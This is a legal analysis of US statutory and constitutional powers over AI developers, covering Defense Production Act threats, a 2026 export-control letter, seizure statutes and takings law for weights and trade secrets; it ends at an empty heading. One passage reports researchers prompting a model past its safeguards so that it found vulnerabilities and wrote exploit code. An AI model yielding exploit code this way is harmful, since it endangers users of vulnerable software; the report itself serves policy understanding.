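The government cannot make up for a missing statute by offering payment. In Hooe v. United States (1910), federal officials occupied more of a Washington building than Congress had authorised them to rent. The Supreme Court held that the United States owed the owners nothing for the extra space, since the officials had no authority to take it on the government's behalf. Courts have softened that rule, but a developer that sues for compensation still normally has to accept that officials had the power to take its property. If it disputes that power, it should seek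 an injunction instead.

### The steel seizure of 1952

The leading case is Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer. In late 1951, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union and the steel companies could not agree on wages. A federal board recommended a pay rise, but the companies refused to grant it unless they could raise prices by more than officials would allow. The union called a strike for April 9, 1952. A few hours before the strike was due to start, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running.

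Little changed inside the mills, since Sawyer appointed the companies' own presidents to manage them for the government. The presidents obeyed under protest while their lawyers went to court. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, and Congress took no action.

Truman's lawyers relied on the president's power under the Constitution as a whole, as head of the executive branch and commander in chief, rather than on a statute. On June 2 the Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. Justice Black wrote that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself, and he found it in neither. Two statutes let the president seize plants, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions and called one statute's procedure too cumbersome. Congress had also considered using seizure to deal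 with strikes in 1947 and rejected it. Black did not accept that the companies should wait and claim money later, because earlier cases made it doubtful that they could recover anything for an unlawful seizure.

Judges today rely most on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who had been President Roosevelt's attorney general. He sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about the subject:

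- Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest, because he has his own powers and everything that Congress can delegate.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president can rely only on his own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may share authority, and the result is likely to depend on events.
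- The action conflicts with the express or implied will of Congress. The president's power is then "at its lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had passed three statutes on seizures and strikes and Truman had followed none of them. Chief Justice Vinson, dissenting, thought that a wartime president could hold the situation steady until Congress decided what to do. A president who seized an AI developer after a sudden breakthrough abroad would make the same argument, which failed for Truman even though the country was fighting in Korea.

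The developer would add that Congress gave the president a power to requisition private property in 1950 and let it expire in 1953. The government could reply that Congress does not forbid an action by letting a power lapse. It could also cite Dames & Moore v. Regan (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld a presidential order suspending Americans' legal claims against Iran. No statute expressly allowed the suspension, but the Court inferred approval from related statutes and from Congress's long acceptance of similar settlements. Presidents have no comparable history of taking over technology companies in peacetime, so the inference would be much weaker for an AI developer.

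### The Pentagon's threat and the Defense Production Act

At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms and threatened to use the Defense Production Act if he refused. Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and in January Hegseth had ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. As Rozenshtein argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), whether the threat was lawful depended on exactly what the Pentagon wanted from the company.

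The Act contains, or once contained, four powers that matter to a developer.

Priority orders are the ordinary way to use the Defense Production Act. The president can make a company put a defence order ahead of its other work, and can make it accept the order if he finds the company capable of filling it. The Pentagon uses this power regularly, including for software. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

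Allocation lets the president distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. During the Korean War officials used it to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories. Presidents Trump and Biden used it to redirect medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic, but it has otherwise rarely been used. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats these findings as a condition for using either power, though the statute requires them only for controlling the civilian market.

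The information-gathering power covers reports, records, testimony and inspections. President Biden's rules on safety tests and computing clusters rested on it.

The requisition power, which expired in 1953, let the president take equipment, supplies and facilities outright if he paid compensation. He had to find that the need was immediate, that no other source would do, and that he had exhausted every reasonable way of getting the property by agreement.

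The Act also lets the government lend to companies, subsidise them and buy from them, but a company can turn that money down.

| Power | Supply the existing model | Remove its usage limits | Retrain it or hand over the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | Yes | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Allocation | Probably | The government's best argument | Weak, especially for weights |
| Information-gathering | No | No | Reports and inspections only |
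| Requisition (until 1953) | Poor fit for a service | Not needed if the government held the model | Closest fit |

#### Supplying the existing model

A priority order for ordinary access to Claude would almost certainly be lawful. The Pentagon would get the same service as other customers, but first when capacity was short. Anthropic could still charge its usual price, because the Commerce Department's regulations normally let a supplier reject a buyer who will not meet its regular terms. They also bar the supplier from giving the government worse terms than comparable customers.

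The same power covers compute, so the Pentagon could order a cloud company to run military work ahead of a developer's training run. The delay could hurt the developer badly. The developer could not recover its losses from the cloud company, because the Act protects companies from liability for damages when they break contracts to comply.

#### Removing the usage limits

This is probably what the Pentagon wanted in February. Its lawyers could argue that Claude without the contractual limits is the same model with the same weights, sold on different terms. The regulation that protects a supplier's regular terms is an obstacle to an ordinary priority order, but it applies "unless" the Commerce Department directs otherwise, so the government can remove it. The allocation power goes further, since the president may allocate services "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as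 he thinks necessary.

Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service it sells, and that Claude without them would be a new product because it offers that version to nobody. The Act does not clearly let officials order a company to make a new product. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought that neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power makes the government's argument the stronger one.

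Anthropic can also point to the word "allocate", which ordinarily means dividing a limited supply among those who want it. The Pentagon had no shortage of Claude but wanted to use it for purposes that Anthropic had excluded, so rationing copper is a poor precedent. This seems the better reading of the Act, but a judge reluctant to second-guess the military in wartime could easily rely on the Act's phrase about conditions instead.

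#### Retraining the model or handing over the weights

An order to retrain Claude without its safety training would look much more like an order for a new product. By default, the regulations let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, notes that some federal agencies believe they can compel such work anyway. He disagrees, writing that if Congress had meant this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The government's textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology.

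Courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear words from Congress before officials can claim a power of great economic or political importance. Four days before Hegseth's threat, the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs in Learning Resources v. Trump, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. The doctrine helps a developer less than it helped the importers, because Congress plainly meant the Defense Production Act to let presidents give companies orders, and the dispute is only about how far those orders can go.

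The closest precedent is the government's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that the government wanted a power that Congress had chosen not to give it. But the government had relied on the All Writs Act, a general statute about court orders. The Defense Production Act was written to compel companies, so the government's position would be stronger under it than it was against Apple. Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech question that no court has settled.

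Weights differ because they already exist. The government could call them "materials", which the Act defines to include some technical information, and order a copy. But the regulations let a supplier refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. This exception could cover most developers of closed models, which sell access and keep the weights. A developer that has licensed its weights to run on customers' own machines or on classified networks would find it harder to rely on the exception.

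The developer's best argument is that Congress dealt with outright acquisition separately. It put requisition in its own part of the Act, with its own conditions and a duty to pay, and then let that part expire. If officials could take the weights permanently by "allocating" them to the Pentagon, Congress would have had little reason to write the requisition power at all. The information-gathering power does not authorise acquisition either. It might let officials inspect how a developer stores its weights, but Congress granted it for finding facts and enforcing the Act, and taking a working copy of the model goes far beyond those purposes.

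#### The threat as leverage

Hegseth was also threatening to treat Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that national defence depended on its product. Anthropic refused to concede, and the Pentagon blacklisted it without Hegseth issuing an order under the Act, so no court has tested these readings. If he had issued one, Anthropic would most likely have complied under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and asked a judge for a temporary restraining order within days.

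A threat can work even if the government never issues an order. Baker observes that "the availability of potential authority" may be enough to get a result through consultation. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, which left Anthropic on its own.

#### Whether the Act is still in force

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. Those provisions lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress did not revive them until November. The stopgap funding bill printed in the Congressional Record (2026) moved a later deadline, September 30, 2026, to December 11, 2026. President Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*. In early December the Act is therefore still in force, but most of it will expire within days unless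 Congress extends it again.

If the Defense Production Act lapses, the government loses the power to issue new priority and allocation orders under it. Companies that break contracts to comply with such orders would still be protected, because that protection is among the few provisions that do not expire (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025).

In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 and confine its priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service says this could restrict the president's use of those powers, but a president declares a national emergency largely at his own discretion, so the limit would probably give developers little protection. The bill also leaves open whether officials can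 order a company to make something new.

### The export-control letter of June 2026

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic was a more serious use of an old statute, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick actually issued it. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was open to the public. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past some of those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Lutnick issued the order in a letter on June 12.

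#### The two legal grounds

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

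The regulation covers the stated worry but not an order this broad. Lutnick warned that military-intelligence users in countries of concern might obtain the models, according to the Reuters reporter Freifeld, who saw the letter. Yet he applied the licence requirement to every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons with no connection to those countries. The government could argue that anyone with an account can pass on what the model produces, so a list of forbidden countries would not keep that output from Chinese intelligence. That is a fair point about online services, but it would also justify a worldwide ban on almost any powerful software, which is hard to reconcile with a regulation that names particular countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has often used such letters to restrict chip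 sales to specific buyers in China, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The emerging-technology section requires an interagency process and public notice. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether he had followed these requirements. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that is-informed letters did not need one. That may be a good answer for the military-intelligence regulation, which provides for such letters, but it does not explain how the department could use the emerging-technology section without the process Congress required.

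#### Whether remote access is an export

Neither ground helps the government unless Anthropic was exporting something. Under the 2018 Act, exporting includes sending a controlled item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country (a "deemed export"). Giving a foreign engineer a copy of the weights would probably count, because the weights are the technology itself. The letter's legal basis was therefore strongest for Anthropic's foreign staff who work directly with the weights.

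Ordinary customers send prompts to a server and receive answers, but they never receive the weights. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". The Commerce Department had long treated such access as outside its rules. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised companies that using software remotely through the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, it explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

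Critics of the letter also cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House passed in January 2026 that would extend export controls to remote access. They argue that the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had this power. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and courts are wary of using a later bill to interpret an older statute.

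The government's best argument is that some of a model's answers may be controlled technology. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If the model sends a user in another country working instructions for a cyberweapon, those instructions might meet the definition, and the user has certainly received them. Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), finds this reading arguable, but adds that it would justify cutting off all foreign users only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers.

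Lutnick's letter instead imposed the licence requirement on the two models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to build. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that answers the model has not yet given are only potential access, which the department had said was not a release.

The government could instead point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a great many questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If users can copy much of a model's ability this way, access starts to resemble a transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed-export rules cover source code but not the finished program, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the program with great effort. The analogy is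 useful but not decisive, because distillation may be far easier than reconstructing source code and may capture the abilities that worry the government most.

The facts were also in dispute. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the Amazon researchers' method could make a cyberweapon operational and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the method narrow and later reported that every model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a stake in that result, but if its tests are right, blocking Fable 5 did little to keep that skill from anyone.

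On an ordinary reading of the statute, Anthropic had the better argument about remote access, but it might still have lost in court. With ordinary review barred, the company would probably have had to show that Lutnick had plainly exceeded his powers, and a new and doubtful interpretation is not always a plain violation. In Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. That ruling rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, whose review provisions do not cover these controls, so how far it applies in an export case is uncertain.

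#### Withdrawal without a ruling

While it negotiated, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon researchers' method in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users the next day.

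Anthropic promised much more than the repair. It said it would give officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and set aside staff and a "significant" amount of compute for joint research. Some of this extended earlier voluntary work. The government now had many of the things a licensing authority would ask for without a licensing statute, and no judge had decided whether it could have demanded them.

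HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may bring faster and better results than a lawsuit. That was probably true for Anthropic in June, because models age quickly and a court would have offered little review. But the department kept its interpretation of the export rules. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

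### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, or IEEPA, is the basis for most American financial sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over an unusual threat from abroad, the president can block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

In 2025 President Trump used the power to "regulate" imports in IEEPA to set tariffs on goods from most of the world. In Learning Resources v. Trump, decided on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts stressed that Congress had listed many powers in the Act without mentioning tariffs or duties, and that no earlier president had used it to impose them. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined him in applying the major questions doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached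 the same result by ordinary interpretation.

The ruling makes it harder for a president to claim that IEEPA's general words let him run AI companies. The Act allows confiscation only when the United States is at war or under attack, and only of property belonging to foreigners involved in the hostilities. That power does not cover an American-owned data centre, even in wartime. The president could freeze a foreign-owned data centre, and its owner would keep title but could not sell it or earn anything from it without a licence. He could also freeze a foreign investor's shares in an American developer, but that would not give him control of the company.

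The government could also use IEEPA to cut off a developer's foreign customers. The Treasury already bars American companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia. However, Congress has forbidden presidents to use the Act to regulate "informational materials", even indirectly. In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked restrictions on TikTok partly for this reason. Legion made a similar argument about Fable 5 in its suit. A court could go either way, because a model's written answers look like informational materials but might also be a service.

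### Seizing a data centre

Two older statutes still let the president take over factories, but only after he has placed an order. The Selective Service Act of 1948, one of the laws that Truman chose not to use, applies in peacetime as well as in war. It lets the president order articles or materials that Congress has authorised the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces. If the operator of a "plant, mine, or other facility" refuses the order, fails to fill it or will not offer fair terms, the government can take possession of the facility and run it to produce what it ordered, but it must pay fair compensation.

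The other law, on industrial mobilisation, derives from a 1916 statute and applies only in wartime or when war is imminent. The president can order from a company necessary products of a kind it makes or could make. If the company refuses, he can seize a plant that makes military supplies or could readily be converted to make them. A company would probably dispute whether an undeclared conflict counts as a time of war.

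A data centre fits the phrase "other facility" in the 1948 Act better than it fits "plant" in the mobilisation law. Under both, it is harder to establish what the government would be ordering. Congress had goods such as shells and steel in mind, and access to a model over a network is more like a service than an article or a material. The Pentagon would have a stronger case if it ordered a copy of a model for its own classified servers, although a general-purpose model is not obviously bought "exclusively" for the armed forces. Even if it succeeded, it would gain only the right to operate the building to fill its order. Neither statute has a provision for taking permanent ownership of the weights stored there or making the researchers stay.

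Many developers rent their compute, which complicates a seizure further. The cloud company operating the data centre might be willing to fill the Pentagon's order, and neither law would then let the president seize the building over the developer's refusal to cooperate.

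## Which of a developer's assets the Constitution treats as property

If a statute authorises the measure, a developer that wants payment, and usually one that wants a hearing, must show that the government took its property. The Constitution protects property without defining it, so courts look to other law, mainly state law, to see what a person owns.

Board of Regents v. Roth (1972) concerned a lecturer whom a Wisconsin university declined to rehire after his one-year contract ended. The Supreme Court held that due process protects a benefit if the person has a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to it under existing rules. The lecturer had no such claim because neither his contract nor state law promised him another year. Courts define property more narrowly when someone seeks compensation for a taking, so a developer who loses some assets is entitled to a hearing but not to compensation.

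### Chips, buildings and rented compute

Chips and data centres are ordinary property. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Supreme Court held that the takings clause protects movable goods as well as land. Lenders may have a claim too, because developers and cloud companies often borrow against their chips. In Armstrong v. United States (1960), the Court made the government pay suppliers whose liens on unfinished Navy boats became worthless when the Navy took the boats.

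A developer that leases a whole building also has a property interest in it. In 1945 the Court required the government to pay General Motors for the wartime use of a warehouse that the company held on a long lease.

A developer that buys computing time from a cloud company is in a weaker position than one that owns its machines. In Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States (1923), a trading company had a contract to buy steel plate at well below the market price. During the First World War the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire 1918 output and told it not to fill the contract. The Supreme Court held that the government owed Omnia nothing because it had taken the steel and only frustrated the contract. By the same reasoning, if the government requisitioned a cloud company's machines, it would pay the cloud company, and a developer that lost a training run would probably get nothing.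 The developer would have a stronger claim if officials took over the contract itself and used the capacity the developer had reserved, because courts treat valid contracts as property.

### Why weights depend on secrecy

Officials who seize a server take a machine with a market price. If they only copy the weights, the developer keeps its model but loses exclusive control of it. The developer needs a legal right to that control to claim payment for the copy.

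Trade-secret law is the main source of a property right in model weights. Secret weights usually qualify because a rival with a copy could run the model without paying to train it, and because developers restrict access to the files. Selling access to the model does not disclose the weights. A developer with careless security would have a weaker claim.

Copyright probably does not protect a model's weights. As Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, copyright requires a human author, and a mathematical training process produces the weights. A developer could answer that engineers choose the architecture, the data and the training method, much as a photographer chooses the scene and the light. But engineers do not decide the value of any particular weight, whereas a photographer largely decides how the picture will look. In 2025 the D.C. Circuit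 confirmed that copyright needs a human author, but did not say how much a person must contribute when a machine does the rest. Copyright does protect the code that engineers write to train and run a model.

Patents cover some AI inventions, but only if the developer can define them specifically and they are more than abstract ideas. Musser argues that most progress comes instead from better data, more computing power and know-how, which only trade-secret law protects. Applying for a patent also normally makes the invention public.

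#### Published and leaked weights

Publication ends a trade secret but not a copyright or patent, so a developer that posts its weights for anyone to download gives up any trade secret in them. Its licence terms may still bind people who accept them, but the government could use a public copy without taking a trade secret.

A developer keeps its trade secret rights in leaked information until that information becomes generally available. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. After such a leak, the owner can sue whoever broke confidence and ask a court to bar people from using or sharing copies they know are stolen. In 2004 a California appeals court lifted an order against a man who had posted code for unscrambling DVDs, because the code had already spread so widely that it was probably no longer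 secret. If federal officials caused the leak, the developer could argue that the government had destroyed its property.

Trade-secret law also allows reverse engineering, so it protects a model's weights better than its capabilities. Outsiders can copy some of those capabilities by distillation, which means training another model on the first one's outputs, and can sometimes test whether particular data went into a model's training. If the Pentagon built its own system by distilling a developer's public model, it might break the terms of service, but it would probably not take a trade secret.

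### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

The Supreme Court has considered only once whether the government must pay for a trade secret. The case involved Monsanto, which made pesticides. Companies had to submit test data to register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it, and Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing its health, safety and environmental data.

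In 1978 Congress let the EPA publish most data of this kind and use one company's data when considering a rival's application. For most data, the rival had to offer to pay the original company if it relied on the data within 15 years. If the two could not agree on a price, either could demand binding arbitration, and courts could review the result only for fraud or misrepresentation. The original company lost its right to payment if it refused to take part. Monsanto sued, and a trial judge blocked the EPA from using these provisions.

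*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) held that the takings clause protects trade secrets if state law treats them as property, as Missouri's did. An owner can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, and it passes to the bankruptcy trustee if the owner goes bankrupt. Its value comes from the owner's right to exclude others, so an owner loses the property once rivals may use the information, even if the data remain useful to the owner.

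In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, the EPA argued that a federal statute could override Missouri's property law. Justice Blackmun, writing for the Court, answered that if it could, the takings clause would mean nothing. By the same logic, Congress could not avoid paying developers for existing model weights by declaring that the weights belong to the public.

The Court then asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over each set of data:

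- Before October 22, 1972, the pesticide statute did not say whether the EPA could publish or reuse safety data. A general criminal law, the Trade Secrets Act, punished officials who disclosed secrets without authority, but the Court held that this was not a promise to the companies. Monsanto had no claim.
- From October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978, a company could mark data as trade secrets. For data that qualified, the statute barred the EPA from publishing them or using them for a rival without consent. The Court held that this explicit guarantee created a reasonable expectation, and that breaking it would be a taking unless arbitration made up the loss.
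- From October 1, 1978, the statute told companies in advance what the EPA could do with their data. Monsanto had no claim, because it had accepted those terms in exchange for the right to sell pesticides.

Justice O'Connor disagreed about the data from before 1972. She thought that a criminal law against disclosure created at least as strong an expectation of confidentiality as the 1972 statute, which punished officials only if they disclosed data with intent to defraud. She also distinguished publication from use inside the agency, which might help an American rival but would not affect Monsanto's position in foreign markets.

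Monsanto lost the injunction that the trial judge had granted. The Court held that a company cannot stop an authorised taking for public use if it can sue for payment afterwards, and Monsanto could sue under the Tucker Act. Where the statute provided for arbitration, Monsanto had to complete it before claiming any shortfall from the government. The statute offered no payment for publication, so Monsanto could bring that claim without arbitrating first. Its challenge to the arbitration scheme was premature because no arbitrator had yet made an award.

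The Monsanto ruling gives AI developers a strong argument that secret weights are property, but weaker protection for secrets they hand to regulators. A developer that lets federal testers examine an unreleased model needs an explicit promise of confidentiality, preferably in a statute, because the Trade Secrets Act alone did not help Monsanto. The government would have a harder case if officials copied the weights from the developer's own servers, since the developer would not have handed them over on the government's terms.

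### Patents and cigarette recipes

Patents look more like property than trade secrets do, but their status under the takings clause is less certain. Zoltek, a carbon-fibre maker, claimed that the makers of the F-22 fighter had used its patented process. In 2006 the Federal Circuit held that a company has no constitutional claim when the government infringes its patent. In 2012 the full court set that ruling aside because it found that a federal statute on government use of patents covered Zoltek's claim, and left the constitutional question open. In Oil States v. Greene's Energy (2018), the Supreme Court let the Patent Office cancel patents without a trial because they are "public franchises", rights that the government grants. The Court added that its decision did not mean patents fall outside the takings or due process clauses.

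Musser relies on both lines of authority to argue that the status of intellectual property is unclear. Those authorities do little to weaken the Monsanto ruling, because a company acquires a trade secret by developing information and keeping it secret, without a government grant, and the Supreme Court still cites Monsanto with approval.

Courts have said little about when a disclosure law takes a trade secret. According to Musser, only one court has struck down a whole statute on this ground. In Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose the ingredients of their products. Two judges formed the majority but gave different reasons. One thought publication would destroy the entire property right, which is enough for a taking without weighing anything else. The other would have limited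 that rule to land, but found a taking under the Penn Central test, which weighs the owner's loss, the owner's expectations and the character of the government's action.

Any law that forced an AI developer to publish its weights would automatically be a taking under the first judge's approach, but under the second judge's, the state could still defend the law by showing that the developer should have expected it. Massachusetts had also provided no way to pay the companies, whereas the pesticide statute offered arbitration for most data.

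### xAI and California's training-data law

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, has brought the first major test of these ideas for AI. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems that the public can use to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the twelve topics that the summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (in general ranges if the developer prefers), whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether and why it cleaned or modified them. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers systems released since the start of 2022. It does not require developers to publish weights or source code, as CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB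 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, points out.

xAI sued on December 29, 2025. The next day it posted a short disclosure that it said revealed no secrets. Its argument, set out in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), is that the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them are trade secrets. Rivals who knew its sources could buy the same data. xAI added that it makes employees sign confidentiality agreements and limits which datasets each of them can open.

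xAI argued that the law takes its property in two ways. First, publication would destroy its right to exclude others, which is a per se taking, meaning a court finds it without weighing factors. Second, the law would fail the Penn Central test, which does weigh them, because xAI began investing in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill in January 2024, and expected trade-secret law to protect its work. LawAI, a legal research institute, agrees that covering models released before the law existed could strengthen the claim. xAI asked for an injunction instead of money because, it said, California offers no way to compensate it.

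Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. He accepted that xAI had standing, because it plainly did not want to disclose more and the state would not rule out enforcement. But he found that xAI had not described its secrets specifically enough. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI said in its own complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets. xAI did not claim there that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026) quote the judge's concession that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets" in *Trade Secrets 2026*.

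xAI's takings claim failed at this stage because of what its complaint alleged, so a better-documented claim could still succeed. A developer would have to say which dataset or method it wants to protect, why rivals do not know about it, and which of the twelve topics would force it to reveal it. The last of these may be the hardest to show, since a summary can name broad sources and give sizes in ranges. Courts routinely let companies file such details under seal. Weights raise fewer of these problems because a developer can identify the exact file and show that nobody outside has it.

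xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard argument on November 18. The panel appeared sceptical, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, and cited its recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. xAI had tried to distinguish the drug-price case, which concerned an Oregon law. Oregon officials decide case by case whether the public needs to see a company's secret, while AB 2013 applies to every developer without such a step.

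The appeals court had not ruled by November 28, and the trial judge has paused his case in the meantime (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Developers must still comply with the law. The appeal also covers xAI's claims that the law compels speech and is too vague. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* predicts that a win on property would threaten other AI transparency laws less than a win on speech would. That seems right, because a court would have to identify particular secrets to find a taking, and many disclosure laws do not require developers to reveal any.

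### Licences and permits

The difference between the two meanings of property is clearest for licences. In Bell v. Burson (1971), a child rode her bicycle into the side of an uninsured Georgia clergyman's car. State law suspended the driving licence of any uninsured driver in an accident who did not post security for the damages claimed, and officials would not consider whether he was at fault. He needed to drive to reach his rural congregations. The Supreme Court held that because people may come to depend on a licence for their living, the state could not suspend his without a hearing on whether he was likely to be liable.

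An AI developer with a licence to release or run a model could argue that the licence is property. Under Roth, it would need a law that limits the grounds for revoking the licence, because it has no entitlement to keep a licence that officials can revoke for any reason. A new applicant usually has a weaker claim than a licence holder, unless the law requires officials to approve everyone who meets fixed conditions.

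Owning an asset does not always entitle a company to compensation when the government restricts its sale. In 1989 the government suspended and then revoked Mitchell Arms's federal permits to import semi-automatic rifles, after deciding that such rifles were not suitable for sport. In 1993 the Federal Circuit held that the government did not owe the company compensation. The company still owned its rifles, but its ability to sell them in the United States had come from the permits, which were always subject to government control.

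American Pelagic Fishing lost a larger investment. It spent about $40 million buying and refitting a very large trawler, the Atlantic Star, and obtained permits to catch mackerel and herring off the East Coast. In 1997 Congress cancelled the permits and set size and engine limits that excluded the ship. A trial judge awarded the company more than $37 million, but the Federal Circuit reversed that award in 2004. The court reasoned that the company could not sell its permits or use them to keep others out, and that owning a ship does not include a right to fish in federal waters.

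This split is largely practical. A hearing costs the government little and helps it avoid mistakes, but if it had to pay every licence holder whenever it tightened a rule, it could hardly change policy. A permit that holders can buy and sell comes closer to property. In 2005 the Federal Circuit accepted that tradable peanut quotas were property but required no payment, because Congress had kept the power to end the programme.

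If Congress created a licence to release powerful models, the government would cite these cases when it revoked one. The developer could reply that fishing in federal waters and importing guns had always required federal permission, whereas companies had been free to run their own software on their own machines. That argument is good for a model built before the licensing law, weaker for a later model, and weak for foreign sales, since courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with other countries.

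In College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid (1999), the Supreme Court said that a company's assets, including its goodwill, are property, but that the activity of doing business and making a profit is not. The sales that Anthropic lost while Fable 5 was offline would therefore not count as property on their own. Anthropic would have to argue that the June order took the model or the company's contracts with customers.

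The table assumes that a statute authorises the measure. Whether a particular measure goes far enough to be a taking is a separate question.

| Asset | Property for payment? | Property for a hearing? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres the developer owns | Yes | Yes |
| A leased building | Yes, for the value of the lease | Yes |
| Cloud capacity under contract | Probably not if the government takes the cloud company's machines | Only if officials act against the contract itself |
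| Secret weights and training methods | Yes, if they qualify as trade secrets | Yes |
| Information about training data | Only if the developer can identify a specific secret | Same condition |
| Weights that are public or have leaked widely | Probably not, unless copyright applies | Probably not |
| Source code written by people | As a trade secret if secret; the status of copyright is less settled | Yes |
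| Patents | Unsettled, though a statute provides payment for federal use | Yes |
| A licence that officials can revoke only for stated reasons | Usually not | Yes |
| A licence that officials can revoke at will | No | No |
| Hoped-for sales and future government contracts | No | No, though damage to reputation may support a separate claim |

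## When the government must pay for a seizure or a restriction

A developer that owns an asset can claim payment only if the government takes it. If the government takes possession, it must nearly always pay, however good its reasons. If it only limits what the owner may do with the asset, judges weigh several factors, and the owner usually loses.

### Physical seizure

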